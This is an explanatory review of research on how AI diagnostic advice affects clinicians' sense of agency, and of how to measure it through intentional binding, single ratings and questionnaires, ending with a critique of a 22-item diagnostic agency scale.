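# How AI diagnostic advice affects clinicians' sense of agency, and how to measure it

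## What it means to feel that a diagnosis is one's own

Diagnostic decision-support software helps a clinician diagnose a patient by giving, for example, a suggested diagnosis, a probability or an explanation. The clinician still makes the decision and signs for it, but it may not feel like their own. That feeling is part of what psychologists call the *sense of agency*, the experience of being the author of an action or decision and of controlling it. Psychologists have studied it for about thirty years, mostly with button presses and hand movements. Research on clinicians who take advice from AI is recent and scarce.

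Suppose a physician on a medical ward sees a 64-year-old man who has been short of breath for two days. A surgeon replaced his knee three weeks ago. His ankles are swollen, the left more than the right, and he has a history of heart trouble, so she leans towards heart failure. She enters her findings into the AI tool. It ranks pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, first, with a probability of 70% and a short explanation based on the recent operation and the uneven swelling. She re-examines the leg, considers the explanation, and records pulmonary embolism.

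The clinician examined the patient, chose what to enter, and could have ignored the list, and her name is on the record. But without the tool she would have written "heart failure". These facts don't settle whether the diagnosis feels like her own. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, a research plan on AI systems that give reasons with their advice, Fregosi (2025) starts from a similar scene and asks whether the system improved the clinician's judgement or merely influenced it. Fregosi also asks whether a clinician who uses such a system every day will still feel fully responsible for the diagnoses she approves.

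### The feeling of control and the judgement "I did that"

People notice their sense of agency mainly when it fails, as when a cursor stops following the mouse. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, calls the experience thin compared with, say, vision, which is one reason it is hard to measure.

Psychologists divide the sense of agency into a *feeling of agency* and a *judgement of agency*. The feeling is the background sense of control a person has while acting. The judgement is the conclusion "I did that", which the person reaches on reflection, using whatever else they know. The two can conflict. In Moore's example, a person alone in a room does something that has an unexpected result. The result does not feel self-made, but the person concludes that it must have been.

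While the physician looks at the leg, she may have a faint feeling of steering her own reasoning. If a researcher asks her an hour later whether the diagnosis was hers, she will make a judgement, and her beliefs about what doctors are supposed to do will influence it. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* (2026), a review, lists beliefs, context and cultural frameworks among the influences on such judgements. Medicine has strong norms about this, so a clinician's "yes, it was my decision" may partly reflect those norms.

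### Where the sense of agency comes from

One account, the comparator model, comes from research on how the brain controls movement. When someone goes to switch on a light, the brain forms a command for the hand and uses a copy of that command (the "efference copy") to predict what the person will feel and see. The brain then compares this prediction with the actual result. The person feels in control if the two match; otherwise, the event seems to come from elsewhere. In support of this model, people feel less control when an experimenter delays or distorts what they see of their own movements.

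A rival account treats agency as an inference. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that people work out that they caused an action much as they work out that one billiard ball moved another. A person feels that a thought caused an act when three conditions hold:

- *priority*: the thought came shortly before the act;
- *consistency*: the thought fitted the act;
- *exclusivity*: no other cause was apparent.

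They tested priority with 51 undergraduates. Each student shared a small board, mounted on a computer mouse, with a confederate who posed as another participant. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys and stopped every 30 seconds or so, while the student heard the names of objects through headphones. On four trials, the confederate steered the cursor to a particular toy and forced the stop there. Students then rated how much they had intended each stop, from 0 to 100. Forced stops averaged 52, and stops that the students were free to make averaged 56. Ratings of forced stops were higher when the student had heard the toy's name one or five seconds before the stop, and lower when the name came 30 seconds before or one second after. The data are incomplete because the confederate could not always force the stop, and each interval has only 27 to 40 usable ratings. Even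 so, students claimed considerable intention for stops that another person had forced.

The reverse error, crediting someone else with one's own action, is more relevant to AI advice. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments in which students pressed "yes" or "no" keys to answer questions on behalf of a partner, believing that they were reading the partner's unconscious finger movements. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly and credited the partner with 37% of the influence, although the partner could not hear the questions. They gave part of the credit for their own answers to a plausible second cause that had contributed nothing. For a physician on the ward, the AI tool is also a plausible second cause, and it is highly visible.

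Neither prediction nor inference is enough alone to explain the sense of agency. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, point out that a prediction drawn from a motor command might explain the quick feeling of control but cannot explain a considered judgment about who did what. Inference has the opposite problem because it comes late and seems to need concepts, yet even crickets can tell their own sounds from others. They propose that the brain combines many cues, weighting each by its reliability. When internal signals are weak, outside cues such as context and results count for more.

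*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) challenges the comparator model more directly. In two experiments with 16 participants each, people aimed a pen at a target on a screen with their hand hidden, and sometimes saw a false hit or a false miss. They rated their control higher when the target turned the colour they wanted, whether or not their hand had moved correctly. If diagnosis works the same way, physicians would feel more strongly that a diagnosis was their own if it later proved right, whoever thought of it first. That is a large extrapolation from a pen-aiming task, though.

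### When the act is a decision

Researchers chose movements for good practical reasons. A key press happens at an exact moment, and an experimenter can delay the tone that follows it by a fraction of a second. This also allows indirect timing tests such as intentional binding, which relies on the finding that people judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than they were. Even for movements, though, it is not always clear what the tasks measure. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, object that researchers conflate control of one's own body with control of outside events, and that all the standard tasks test control of outside events.

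A diagnosis doesn't fit this model well. The movement is trivial, since a physician who types "pulmonary embolism" has no doubt that she typed it. The outcome may take days to appear, and it depends on much besides the physician. When she settles on one explanation and drops another, there is no motor command from which to predict a sensation. Even the inference account would have to be extended, since Wegner and Wheatley guess that a thought must come within roughly 3 to 30 seconds of an act for the act to feel willed, and a diagnosis can take hours. The general idea that people infer authorship from the causes they can see probably applies best to diagnosis.

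Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes three levels of agency, with a separate level for decisions. *Outcome-level agency* is the experience of causing effects in the world ("I made the light turn on"). *Action-level agency* is the experience of starting and controlling one's bodily movements. *Decision-level agency* is the experience of originating and committing to a decision or intention, whether or not any movement follows, as when a physician decides against a scan. For a physician who diagnoses an embolism, the three levels would be the sense of having helped the patient recover, of having typed the entry, and of having settled on the diagnosis.

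Kong's case rests partly on philosophers who treat deciding as a kind of action, and partly on brain research in which deciding and moving appear to share mechanisms. It also has some behavioural support. In a 2021 experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, participants reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had. According to Kong, there is almost no research on the decision level. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency but leave outcome-based measures unchanged. This prediction still needs testing, and the proposed experiment would compare choices people generate themselves with choices they adopt after an "AI agent" has strongly suggested them.

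The prediction makes sense in terms of exclusivity, since advice adds a rival cause, but other research suggests the opposite. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, review experiments in which people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just before it, another arrow flashed up too briefly for them to notice. A patch of colour followed each key press, and people felt more control over the colours when the hidden arrow had agreed with their response, although their real control was the same. The proposed explanation is that an action feels more like one's own when it is easy to choose. In a follow-up, agreeing arrows slowed people's responses but still increased their sense of control, so faster responses did not explain the effect. A tool that makes one diagnosis come easily to mind might therefore strengthen a clinician's sense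 of agency even as it steers her. However, clinicians see the tool's advice, whereas people in the experiments did not notice the hidden arrows, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

Kong defines decision-level agency as the experience of committing to an intention, distinct from confidence or a later evaluation. Yet Kong suggests assessing it mostly by asking people to rate authorship and commitment, and such ratings are judgements made after the fact. Until someone shows that the three levels can be distinguished in data, the scheme is best used as a guide to wording questions. Researchers using it would ask about settling on the diagnosis, and ask separately about entering it and about what happened to the patient.

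### Neighbouring ideas that studies tend to mix

Fregosi defines agency as the experience of both authorship and responsibility, and plans to assess it with items on influence, ownership and responsibility together. Combining them is common and understandable because they usually occur together, but they can occur separately. The table continues the case on the ward, adding that the tool has raised false alarms before and that the hospital requires a written reason from anyone who overrules it.

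| Term | Meaning | The physician who recorded embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | The experience of being the author of a decision and of controlling it | High: she weighed two diagnoses and chose |
| Decision ownership | The feeling that a decision is one's own and rests on one's own judgement | Lower: the idea and much of the reasoning came from the tool |
| Felt responsibility | The feeling of being answerable for a decision and its outcome | High: if blood thinners make the man bleed, she will blame herself |
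| Confidence | How sure she is that the diagnosis is correct | Moderate: she wants a scan |
| Trust | Her willingness to rely on the tool | Low: she accepted this suggestion because the leg bore it out |
| Actual control | What she was in fact able to determine | She could have refused, yet the tool changed her answer |
| Legal liability | Who must answer for harm in law | The same whatever she feels |
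| Professional autonomy | The freedom a profession or its members have to decide how they work | Reduced by the hospital's rule |

Agency and ownership are the hardest pair to keep apart. The opposite pattern to the one in the table is easy to imagine: a physician who thought of embolism at once, but whose hospital forbids her to record it until the tool agrees, may feel that the diagnosis is entirely her own and that the decision is out of her hands. Research on AI-assisted writing and art has met the same split. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that people may claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that it is theirs. For creative work, *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) treats control and ownership as separate measures, while allowing that a sense of control contributes to ownership. What makes someone feel ownership is less certain. In an informal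 survey on everyday tasks, *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found that people's accounts turned on the process more than the output, and on whether they understood what the AI had produced. If that holds for medicine, the walk back to the bedside may matter more to the physician's feeling of ownership than who named the disease first. (In neuroscience "ownership" often means something else, the experience of one's body as belonging to oneself.)

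Actual control is different from all the feelings in the table, and those feelings are a poor guide to it. Moore gives the example of buttons at pedestrian crossings, many of which do nothing because the lights run on timers, though people who press them still feel in control. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* makes the converse point that nobody can calculate felt agency from how a person and an AI system divide the work. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a tool changed a clinician's answer separately from how much she says it did.

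Professional autonomy depends on a physician's working conditions, not on how she feels. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, distinguish the medical profession's freedom to set its own standards from the individual physician's freedom to judge what is medically indicated for a patient. They argue that physicians have this second freedom for the patient's sake, so limiting it can be legitimate if a tool demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients. On their view, a physician has no right to ignore such a tool, but she may depart from its recommendation when she has reasons to think it wrong for a particular patient. A hospital could narrow a physician's autonomy without her noticing, or leave it unchanged while she feels that she is only carrying out instructions.

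### How the advice arrives, and in what order

Most tools of this kind compare a patient's data with patterns learned from many earlier cases. They may give a probability, a marked area on an image, or a ranked list of diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. Much of the research on agency concerns two formats. In the *single-recommendation format*, the clinician receives one diagnosis, usually with an explanation. In the *judicial format*, which Fregosi's group developed, the clinician receives arguments for two rival diagnoses and chooses between them, as a judge does after hearing two sides. Fregosi expects the judicial format to preserve more of the clinician's sense of agency because the clinician has to make an active choice.

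The timing of the advice also varies. In the *human-first order*, the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the advice and may then revise it. In the *AI-first order*, the clinician has the advice from the start. Other authors call the AI's contribution a "second opinion" or a "first opinion", and *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) contrasts a "serial" workflow, in which physicians diagnose first, with a "concurrent" one, in which the AI's input comes during their reasoning. The inference account suggests that the order may matter for agency, because a physician who has already written "embolism" when the tool displays the same word had the thought first, while one who reads the word before examining the patient cannot be sure that she would have thought of it herself.

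In the human-first order, the clinician may keep her first diagnosis to herself or pass it to the tool. If she passes it on, the tool's advice is no longer independent of her. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports this effect. The tool's agreement with a diagnosis it has already seen should count for less, though it may feel just as reassuring.

Clinicians who write about the order tend to favour forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In an essay for *TIME*, Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of a tool for finding swelling and small bleeds on brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find these spots but also raised false alarms, and the team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first. Not all performance data favour that order. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*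 (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders with 70 clinicians. In the preprint, clinicians averaged 85% with the AI as first opinion, 82% with it as second opinion and 75% with conventional resources only. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. If the AI-first order also weakened clinicians' sense of agency, a hospital might face a trade-off between agency and performance.

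### Why a loss of felt agency might matter

Three worries recur, about accountability, vigilance and skill. All of them are hypotheses.

Clinicians may come to see themselves as carrying out an algorithm's output and feel less accountable for the result, a risk that Fregosi describes as building up over time. Moore adds that the sense of agency helps guide whom people hold responsible, and that societies manage behaviour by holding people responsible. The individual clinician often remains liable regardless. If she lost her sense of agency, she would then be legally answerable for decisions that do not seem to be hers, which would harm her even if no patient suffered.

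A clinician who does not feel that a diagnosis is her own may check it less. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (2026) suggests that trainees who consult AI before forming their own hypotheses may anchor on its answer and slip into passive verification, but it labels these effects as conceptual, not established. Felt agency may or may not play a part in them. Moore noted in 2016 that nobody had established a link between sense of agency and performance. A lower sense of agency could even make a clinician more vigilant. A physician who notices that the tool led her to diagnose embolism may look harder for signs that it is wrong, while a colleague who feels wholly in charge has no such prompt. A lower sense of agency is also accurate if the tool did supply the diagnosis.

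Effects on skill are the slowest of the three to appear. Clinicians who don't work through hard cases may lose the ability to do so, or never acquire it, and Doraiswamy and Benioff mention recent studies in which doctors' skills weakened with AI use. But skills can fade from lack of practice even if clinicians' sense of agency doesn't change. To show that the sense of agency itself matters, a study would have to find that clinicians who lose it also lose skill faster than colleagues who use the tool just as often but keep their sense of agency.

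## Choosing between timing tests, single ratings and questionnaires

To find out whether an AI tool has weakened clinicians' sense of agency, researchers can ask clinicians directly, which is called an *explicit* measure, or use an *implicit* one. Moore describes an implicit measure as a correlate of voluntary action from which researchers infer the experience without asking about it. This is appealing in medicine because clinicians know what they are supposed to answer. The most widely used implicit measure is intentional binding.

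### How the binding test works

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced the test in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002). The participant watches a small clock whose single hand completes a turn about every 2.5 seconds. She presses a key at a moment she chooses, and a tone sounds 250 milliseconds (ms) later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or, on other trials, when she heard the tone.

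People misjudge the clock even when they have only one event to time, so the researcher needs a baseline. In separate blocks the participant presses the key and no tone follows, or hears a tone without having pressed anything. The researcher then subtracts:

*shift = average error when press and tone occur together − average error when the event occurs alone*

In a 2002 experiment, participants judged a key press to occur 6 ms late when it happened alone and 21 ms late when a tone followed it, a shift of +15 ms. They judged a tone to occur 15 ms late when it happened alone but 31 ms early when it followed their own key press, a shift of −46 ms. Together, these shifts made the gap between key press and tone seem 61 ms shorter, about a quarter of its real length, an effect called binding. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the shifts reversed, and the twitch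 seemed 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later than when each occurred alone. Because of this reversal, the researchers attributed the binding to intention.

A later variant doesn't use the clock. The participant estimates the gap between her action and its effect in milliseconds, or reproduces it by holding down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last. The researcher compares her answers with those for a similar gap that she did not start. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, compare the two methods. The clock shows whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted, but it takes a long time to administer and is poorly suited to complex visual tasks. Interval estimation is quicker, but it gives only one figure for the whole gap. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological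 study* suggests that clock readings may also be more reliable. But a clinician can't read a scan and watch a clock hand at the same time, so a diagnostic study would almost have to use interval estimation.

Results can depend on how people report the interval. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, tested this online with seven intervals between 200 and 2,600 ms and analysed data from 136 people. Some typed an estimate, and others tapped the space bar twice to reproduce the interval. As the intervals grew, the reproductions became shorter relative to the true length, while the typed estimates were too long in the middle of the range and too short at both ends. Whether acting differed from watching also depended on the method and the interval. When it did, people judged the interval shorter when they only watched, which is the opposite of binding. The researchers attribute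 this to a flaw in their watching condition, in which the on-screen button press was instantaneous and so had an unusually clear start. That flaw makes the experiment poor evidence about binding, but it does not explain why the two methods disagreed.

### Does binding measure agency?

The 2002 comparison varied predictability as well as intention, because participants knew when they would press a key but not when a magnetic pulse would make their finger twitch. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, tried to remove this difference in predictability. Participants either pressed a key themselves, had their finger pushed down onto the key by an experimenter wearing a glove, or did nothing while one external event followed another. In every condition, a cross disappeared from the screen before the first event, so participants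 could tell that it was coming. The real gaps between the two events were 150, 450 or 750 ms, and the average estimates were as follows.

| First event | Gap before a tone (43 people) | Gap before a light (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant presses the key | 287 ms | 245 ms |
| Experimenter pushes the finger | 303 ms | 238 ms |
| External event, no movement | 336 ms | 274 ms |

If intention caused the binding, the values in the first row should be clearly lower than those in the second. Kong and colleagues compared the rows using Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. By convention, a factor above 3 is evidence for an effect and one below one third is evidence against it. For pressing versus being pushed, the factor was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light, which is evidence against intentional binding. For pressing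 versus no movement, it was 61 with the tone and 3.3 with the light. Gaps therefore seemed shorter when the finger moved, but it made little difference who moved it. Kong and colleagues attribute the effect to prediction and bodily sensation. A technical error changed the timing of the external events for 12 people in the tone experiment. Without those people, the factor for pressing versus being pushed fell to 0.22, so the error had not hidden an effect of intention.

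Defenders of the test accept that a causal link between two events can shorten the apparent gap between them, but deny that it explains the whole effect. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) summarises the defence. Scott and colleagues (2022) proposed that binding remains a valid marker for voluntary actions as long as the researcher carefully controls the causal link. Borhani and colleagues (2017) held that a suitable control condition without agency can isolate intention's contribution to binding. Le and colleagues also cite contrary findings from *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024), which repeated an experiment that had found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements.

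The defence is a good rule for designing experiments, but Kong and colleagues followed much the same rule and found little or nothing left for intention to explain. Anyone who uses binding to measure agency should therefore include a passive-movement control and show that it produces weaker binding.

Even if a timing effect did depend on intention, it might not match what people report. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested 78 people with both kinds of measure. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, and reproduced the gap. After each block, they rated how confident they felt that their key presses had produced the tones, on a nine-point scale. The usual binding effect appeared, and people who showed strong binding at one delay tended to show it at the others (correlations of 0.41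 to 0.72). But binding hardly correlated with the ratings (0.08 to 0.17). It also did not correlate significantly with sensory attenuation, another implicit measure, which is based on people hearing tones they caused as quieter.

Dewey and Knoblich caution that participants in their experiment had little reason to doubt who had caused the tones, and most ratings were medium to high. The two measures might agree better where authorship is uncertain, as it is when a clinician accepts a suggestion. However, they do not reliably agree under other conditions either. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019, *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*) found in experiments with a virtual hand that removing a short break between two phases reversed an effect on ratings but not the same effect on binding.

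Binding is also a weak measure of any one person's sense of agency. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, reports that group averages were as expected in two data sets, but that 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other had an action or outcome shift in the wrong direction. A hospital therefore could not use binding scores to identify clinicians who have lost their sense of agency.

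### When a machine does part of the work

The most encouraging result for binding comes from aviation. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, to supervise a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The researchers varied how much of this the computer did:

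- the participant chose, set and engaged the heading;
- the computer chose, and the participant set and engaged;
- the computer chose and set, and the participant only engaged;
- the computer did everything while the participant watched.

Then, 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after engagement, a message reported whether the conflict was over. Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each step up in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings. The two measures were strongly negatively correlated within each person, with an average correlation of −0.84.

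A computer that proposes a heading for a person to carry out is similar to a tool that proposes a diagnosis. The participant pressed the same button at the first three levels, so the movement itself cannot explain why the estimates differed between them. The difference seems to depend on what happened before the press, including who made the decision. This is the best evidence that a timing test could detect the effect of advice.

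Berberian and colleagues' experiment was small. Each person's correlation rests on four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across so few. The effect on estimated delays was also absent at 750 ms. The result does not contradict Dewey and Knoblich, who asked whether people with high ratings also show strong binding. Berberian and colleagues asked whether both measures change when one person's situation changes, which can happen even if people with high ratings do not show strong binding.

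Didion and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Coyle and colleagues, a little help from a computer did not reduce people's sense of agency, but a lot of help did, even when it helped them reach their goal. The results of Didion and colleagues' own experiments, in which a person gives a command and a computer carries it out, are less clear.

In the first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, a key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said a direction and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the gap between key press and beep and overestimated the gap between voice and movement. In the second, with 47 people, participants played a game in which they pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved and won or lost ten points. In one condition they chose the direction with an arrow key; in the other they pressed the space bar and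 the computer chose at random. They underestimated the gap between key press and voice by about 42 ms and overestimated the gap between voice and movement by about 31 ms, though chance could explain the second figure. Choosing the direction made no difference to either estimate, but it made a large difference to the ratings. When participants had chosen a direction and won points, they mostly said that they had caused the character to move. When they had pressed the space bar, they mostly said that they had not.

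Didion and colleagues conclude that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome but could judge that they had caused it. The ratings are stronger evidence for the second claim than the timings are for the first. The researchers had statistically removed the effect of gap length, and errors adjusted this way average zero across the whole data set, so "too short" means short relative to the study's average error. The two gaps also began and ended with different kinds of event, and the study included no matching gap that the participant had not triggered.

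Le and colleagues found a sharper conflict. Participants watched a circle grow and could stop it by pressing the space bar. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red first. In some blocks they worked alone. In others they believed that "Bobby", an artificial partner with a smiling avatar, might stop the circle first. Bobby was a script set to respond on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its full size. On each trial, participants reproduced the time between a tone and the circle's change of colour, then rated their control from 1 to 100. The analysis covered trials on which the participants themselves had acted.

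| | Control rating, alone | Control rating, with Bobby | Reproduced ÷ real gap, alone | Reproduced ÷ real gap, with Bobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (123 people) | 69 | 63 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2 (102 people) | 72 | 62 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control with Bobby than alone, yet they perceived a shorter gap between their action and its outcome. This effect, called binding, is usually read as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues suggest that stopping the circle became more of a choice once Bobby might have done it instead. In the second experiment, control ratings stayed close to those for working alone when Bobby only watched, so the drop in ratings depended on Bobby being able to act. The timing evidence is weaker. The Bayes factor for the difference in binding between working alone and working with Bobby was 2.3 in the first experiment and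 reached 3 only when the researchers combined both experiments. Binding also did not differ significantly between blocks where Bobby was a partner and blocks where Bobby only watched.

The timing test and ratings can disagree, which is a problem for studies of AI advice. A researcher who used only the timing test would conclude that an artificial partner strengthens the sense of agency, while one who used only ratings would conclude that it weakens it. Anyone who uses both should decide beforehand which one answers the study's question. If the question is what clinicians feel about their decisions, the rating has to be the measure that answers it.

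### A fast test for a slow decision

Binding needs a short gap between action and effect, but researchers disagree about how short. Dewey and Knoblich note that in the 2002 study binding was robust at 250 ms and faded at around half a second. *Common intentional binding effects across diverse sensory modalities in touch-free voluntary actions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports binding at 250 ms but not at 550 or 850 ms. Berberian and colleagues saw their effect only at 1,500 ms and above, and other researchers have reported binding at gaps of up to four seconds. A physician may spend five minutes on a case, which is 1,200 times the 250 ms delay in the 2002 study.

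One workaround is to have the physician estimate a short delay at the end of the case, between clicking "confirm" and seeing a message that the record is saved. But this would test her sense of agency over the message, whereas the advice influenced her decision. The flight simulator study gives some hope that earlier stages also affect the estimate, though conflict, decision and result followed one another quickly there, and the decision was simple.

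Timing tests also need many trials, because single time estimates are very noisy. Kong and colleagues collected 66 estimates in each condition, and Dewey and Knoblich collected 180 from each person. Few clinicians will work through 66 realistic cases with advice and 66 without. Nine per condition were enough for Berberian and colleagues, but the differences between their conditions were large. Clinicians would also have to prepare to estimate a delay while still thinking about the patient, which could change how they use the advice.

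### One question, a few, or a full scale

Ratings avoid the problem of time, since a clinician can answer a question about a decision however long it took. But the researcher has to assume that the clinician can tell how much a decision was her own, understands the question as intended, and answers candidly. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* notes that people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and that knowing the outcome may distort their memory of having been in control. Researchers can limit this distortion by asking before they reveal the correct diagnosis. In the study by Le and colleagues, participants rated their control after seeing how many points they had lost and who had acted, so knowing the outcome could have affected their ratings.

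Each of the four experiments with ratings described above used a single question, and all four questions differed. Dewey and Knoblich asked how *confident* people were that they had produced a tone. Berberian and colleagues asked how far people felt they had *caused* an evasive manoeuvre, and Didion and colleagues asked the same about the movement of a character in a game. Le and colleagues asked about *control* over an outcome. The literature calls all of these "explicit agency". But a clinician can feel in control of a diagnosis without feeling that it is hers, and one question can measure only one of those feelings. One study of investment portfolios used a slider that runs from "AI" to "self". On such a slider, a clinician can give the tool more points only by giving herself fewer, although she may feel that both contributed fully.

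**Sensitivity.** A single rating can certainly detect a change. It did so in the flight simulator with 13 people and four response options, but there the computer visibly took over the job. Smaller effects are harder to see through random error, and averaging several items reduces that error. If items correlate with one another at *r* on average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* items:

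*reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Suppose *r* is 0.4. One item then has a reliability of 0.40, four have 0.73 and 22 have 0.94. Suppose a researcher compares two separate groups of clinicians and wants an 80% chance of detecting a tool that truly lowers agency by half a standard deviation. She needs about 160 clinicians per group with one item, 88 with four and 68 with 22, so most of the gain comes from the first few items.

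Repeating a single question over many cases also averages out error, and may be enough if each clinician sees a dozen cases. Repetition does not help if a clinician misunderstands the question, because she will misunderstand it every time. The formula also assumes that all the items measure the same feeling. If a clinician scores high on control and low on ownership, averaging the two gives a middling score that describes neither.

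Adding more items to a questionnaire does not fix a ceiling effect. If nearly every clinician strongly agrees that "the decision was mine", the ratings cannot show a rise and vary too little to analyse well. A 100-point slider gives more room than four options, but only if the wording gives clinicians an honest reason to answer below the maximum. "How much did your own reasoning determine this diagnosis?" is probably less prone to this problem than "Was this your decision?".

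If each answer takes five seconds, a clinician who sees 12 cases needs one minute in total to give a single rating after each case, four minutes to answer four items, and 22 minutes to complete a full scale such as the 22-item one for diagnosis. Few busy clinicians would answer a full scale carefully after every case. It fits better at the end of each condition, but the clinician must then summarise several cases from memory and may give most weight to the last or the most striking.

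Asking clinicians about their agency can change it, an effect called reactivity. A physician who has to rate after every case how far the tool influenced her may begin to guard her independence and reject advice she would otherwise have taken. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers prompt people to reflect on their actions so that they take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. If such prompts work, a questionnaire would have the same effect. A single neutral question probably affects agency less each time than 22 pointed ones, but clinicians answer it 12 times. Researchers can check for reactivity by giving some clinicians the questions only at the end and comparing how often the two groups followed the advice.

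For most experiments on diagnostic advice, a sensible compromise is to give clinicians three to five questionnaire items after each case and score control, ownership and felt responsibility separately.

| Purpose of the study | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compare advice formats over a moderate number of cases | Three to five items after each case, scored by topic | Clinicians become more guarded as the questions recur |
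| Follow agency over many short cases | One slider, with the same wording throughout | It misses changes in anything the question leaves out |
| Describe the experience of a tool in detail | Full scale, once per condition | Answers reflect the most memorable cases |
| Test a theory about the immediate feeling of control | Binding with a passive-movement control, plus a rating | The two measures disagree |
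| Find out how far the tool changed diagnoses | Comparison of the answers themselves | Readers mistake a changed answer for a loss of agency |

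## Building and scoring an agency questionnaire for diagnosis

Only one full sense-of-agency questionnaire seems to exist for AI-assisted diagnosis. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza wrote it for an experiment in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), which compares the single-recommendation format with the judicial format. They knew of no validated instrument for clinical decisions, so they wrote 22 statements and called the result an ad hoc scale.

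Researchers in neighbouring fields have done much the same. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used six items inspired by an older general scale. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* asked people whether features of a creative tool had increased, preserved or diminished "my sense of agency", wording that works only if they know what the phrase means. The 22-item scale is more careful, but its weak points are worth studying because anyone who writes such a questionnaire faces the same choices.

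### The answer format

Nine of the statements are about *influence*, meaning how much the clinician felt the system steered or constrained her. Six are about *responsibility* for the outcome, and seven are about *ownership* of the decisions.

The clinician answers all 22 statements after a block of five cases. In Fregosi's plan for the experiment, the tool's single recommendation is wrong in one case out of five. A clinician who accepts four good recommendations and rejects a bad one therefore has to describe both experiences with the same answer.

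Clinicians rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Four options leave no midpoint, which some people choose to avoid committing themselves. But a physician who really thinks a diagnosis was about half hers also has to lean one way, and a small change in how she feels may not change her answer. Most of the related questionnaires offer seven options.

Clinicians can also choose "not applicable" for statements that do not reflect their experience. This spares them questions that make no sense for them, but the instruction is ambiguous. A clinician who never felt manipulated could strongly disagree that the system manipulated her, which scores 1, or choose "not applicable" because the statement does not reflect her experience, which gives no score. Clinicians who would have chosen a midpoint may also choose "not applicable". Two separate options, "this did not arise"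 and "I can't tell", would be clearer.

Four of the 22 statements are reverse-scored to counter the habit of agreeing with every statement: two in the influence part and one in each of the others. That is enough to identify a careless respondent but too few to correct for the habit. Someone who strongly agreed with all 22 would score 3.3 for influence, 3.5 for responsibility and 3.6 for ownership, all of which are high. If about half the statements in each part were reverse-scored, the same answers would score about 2.5 in every part.

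Reversed statements also cause problems. One is that the system did *not* push the clinician toward biased decisions, so a clinician who felt pushed must disagree with a negative statement to report it. A clinician who felt pushed toward a good decision could truthfully agree and be scored as uninfluenced.

Finally, Fregosi and colleagues mix the statements from all three parts in random order, so that a run of statements on manipulation does not influence the answers on ownership. A clinician who happens to see several manipulation statements first may still be influenced by them. These effects average out over a large group, but they add noise in a small study.

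### What the statements measure

The nine influence statements measure unwelcome pressure more than they measure influence. Six describe pressure that a clinician would resent, such as deliberate steering, manipulation of her final choices, undue influence and restrictions on her freedom to choose. Only one is a neutral statement about whether the system's information influenced her decision-making at all. The physician on the ward, who changed her diagnosis after seeing the tool's ranking, might strongly agree with the neutral statement and strongly disagree that anyone had manipulated her. If she also found the advice easy to ignore and did not doubt herself, she would score 4 on one item and 1 on the other eight. Her average would be 1.33, close to the minimum of 1, even though the tool changed her diagnosis.

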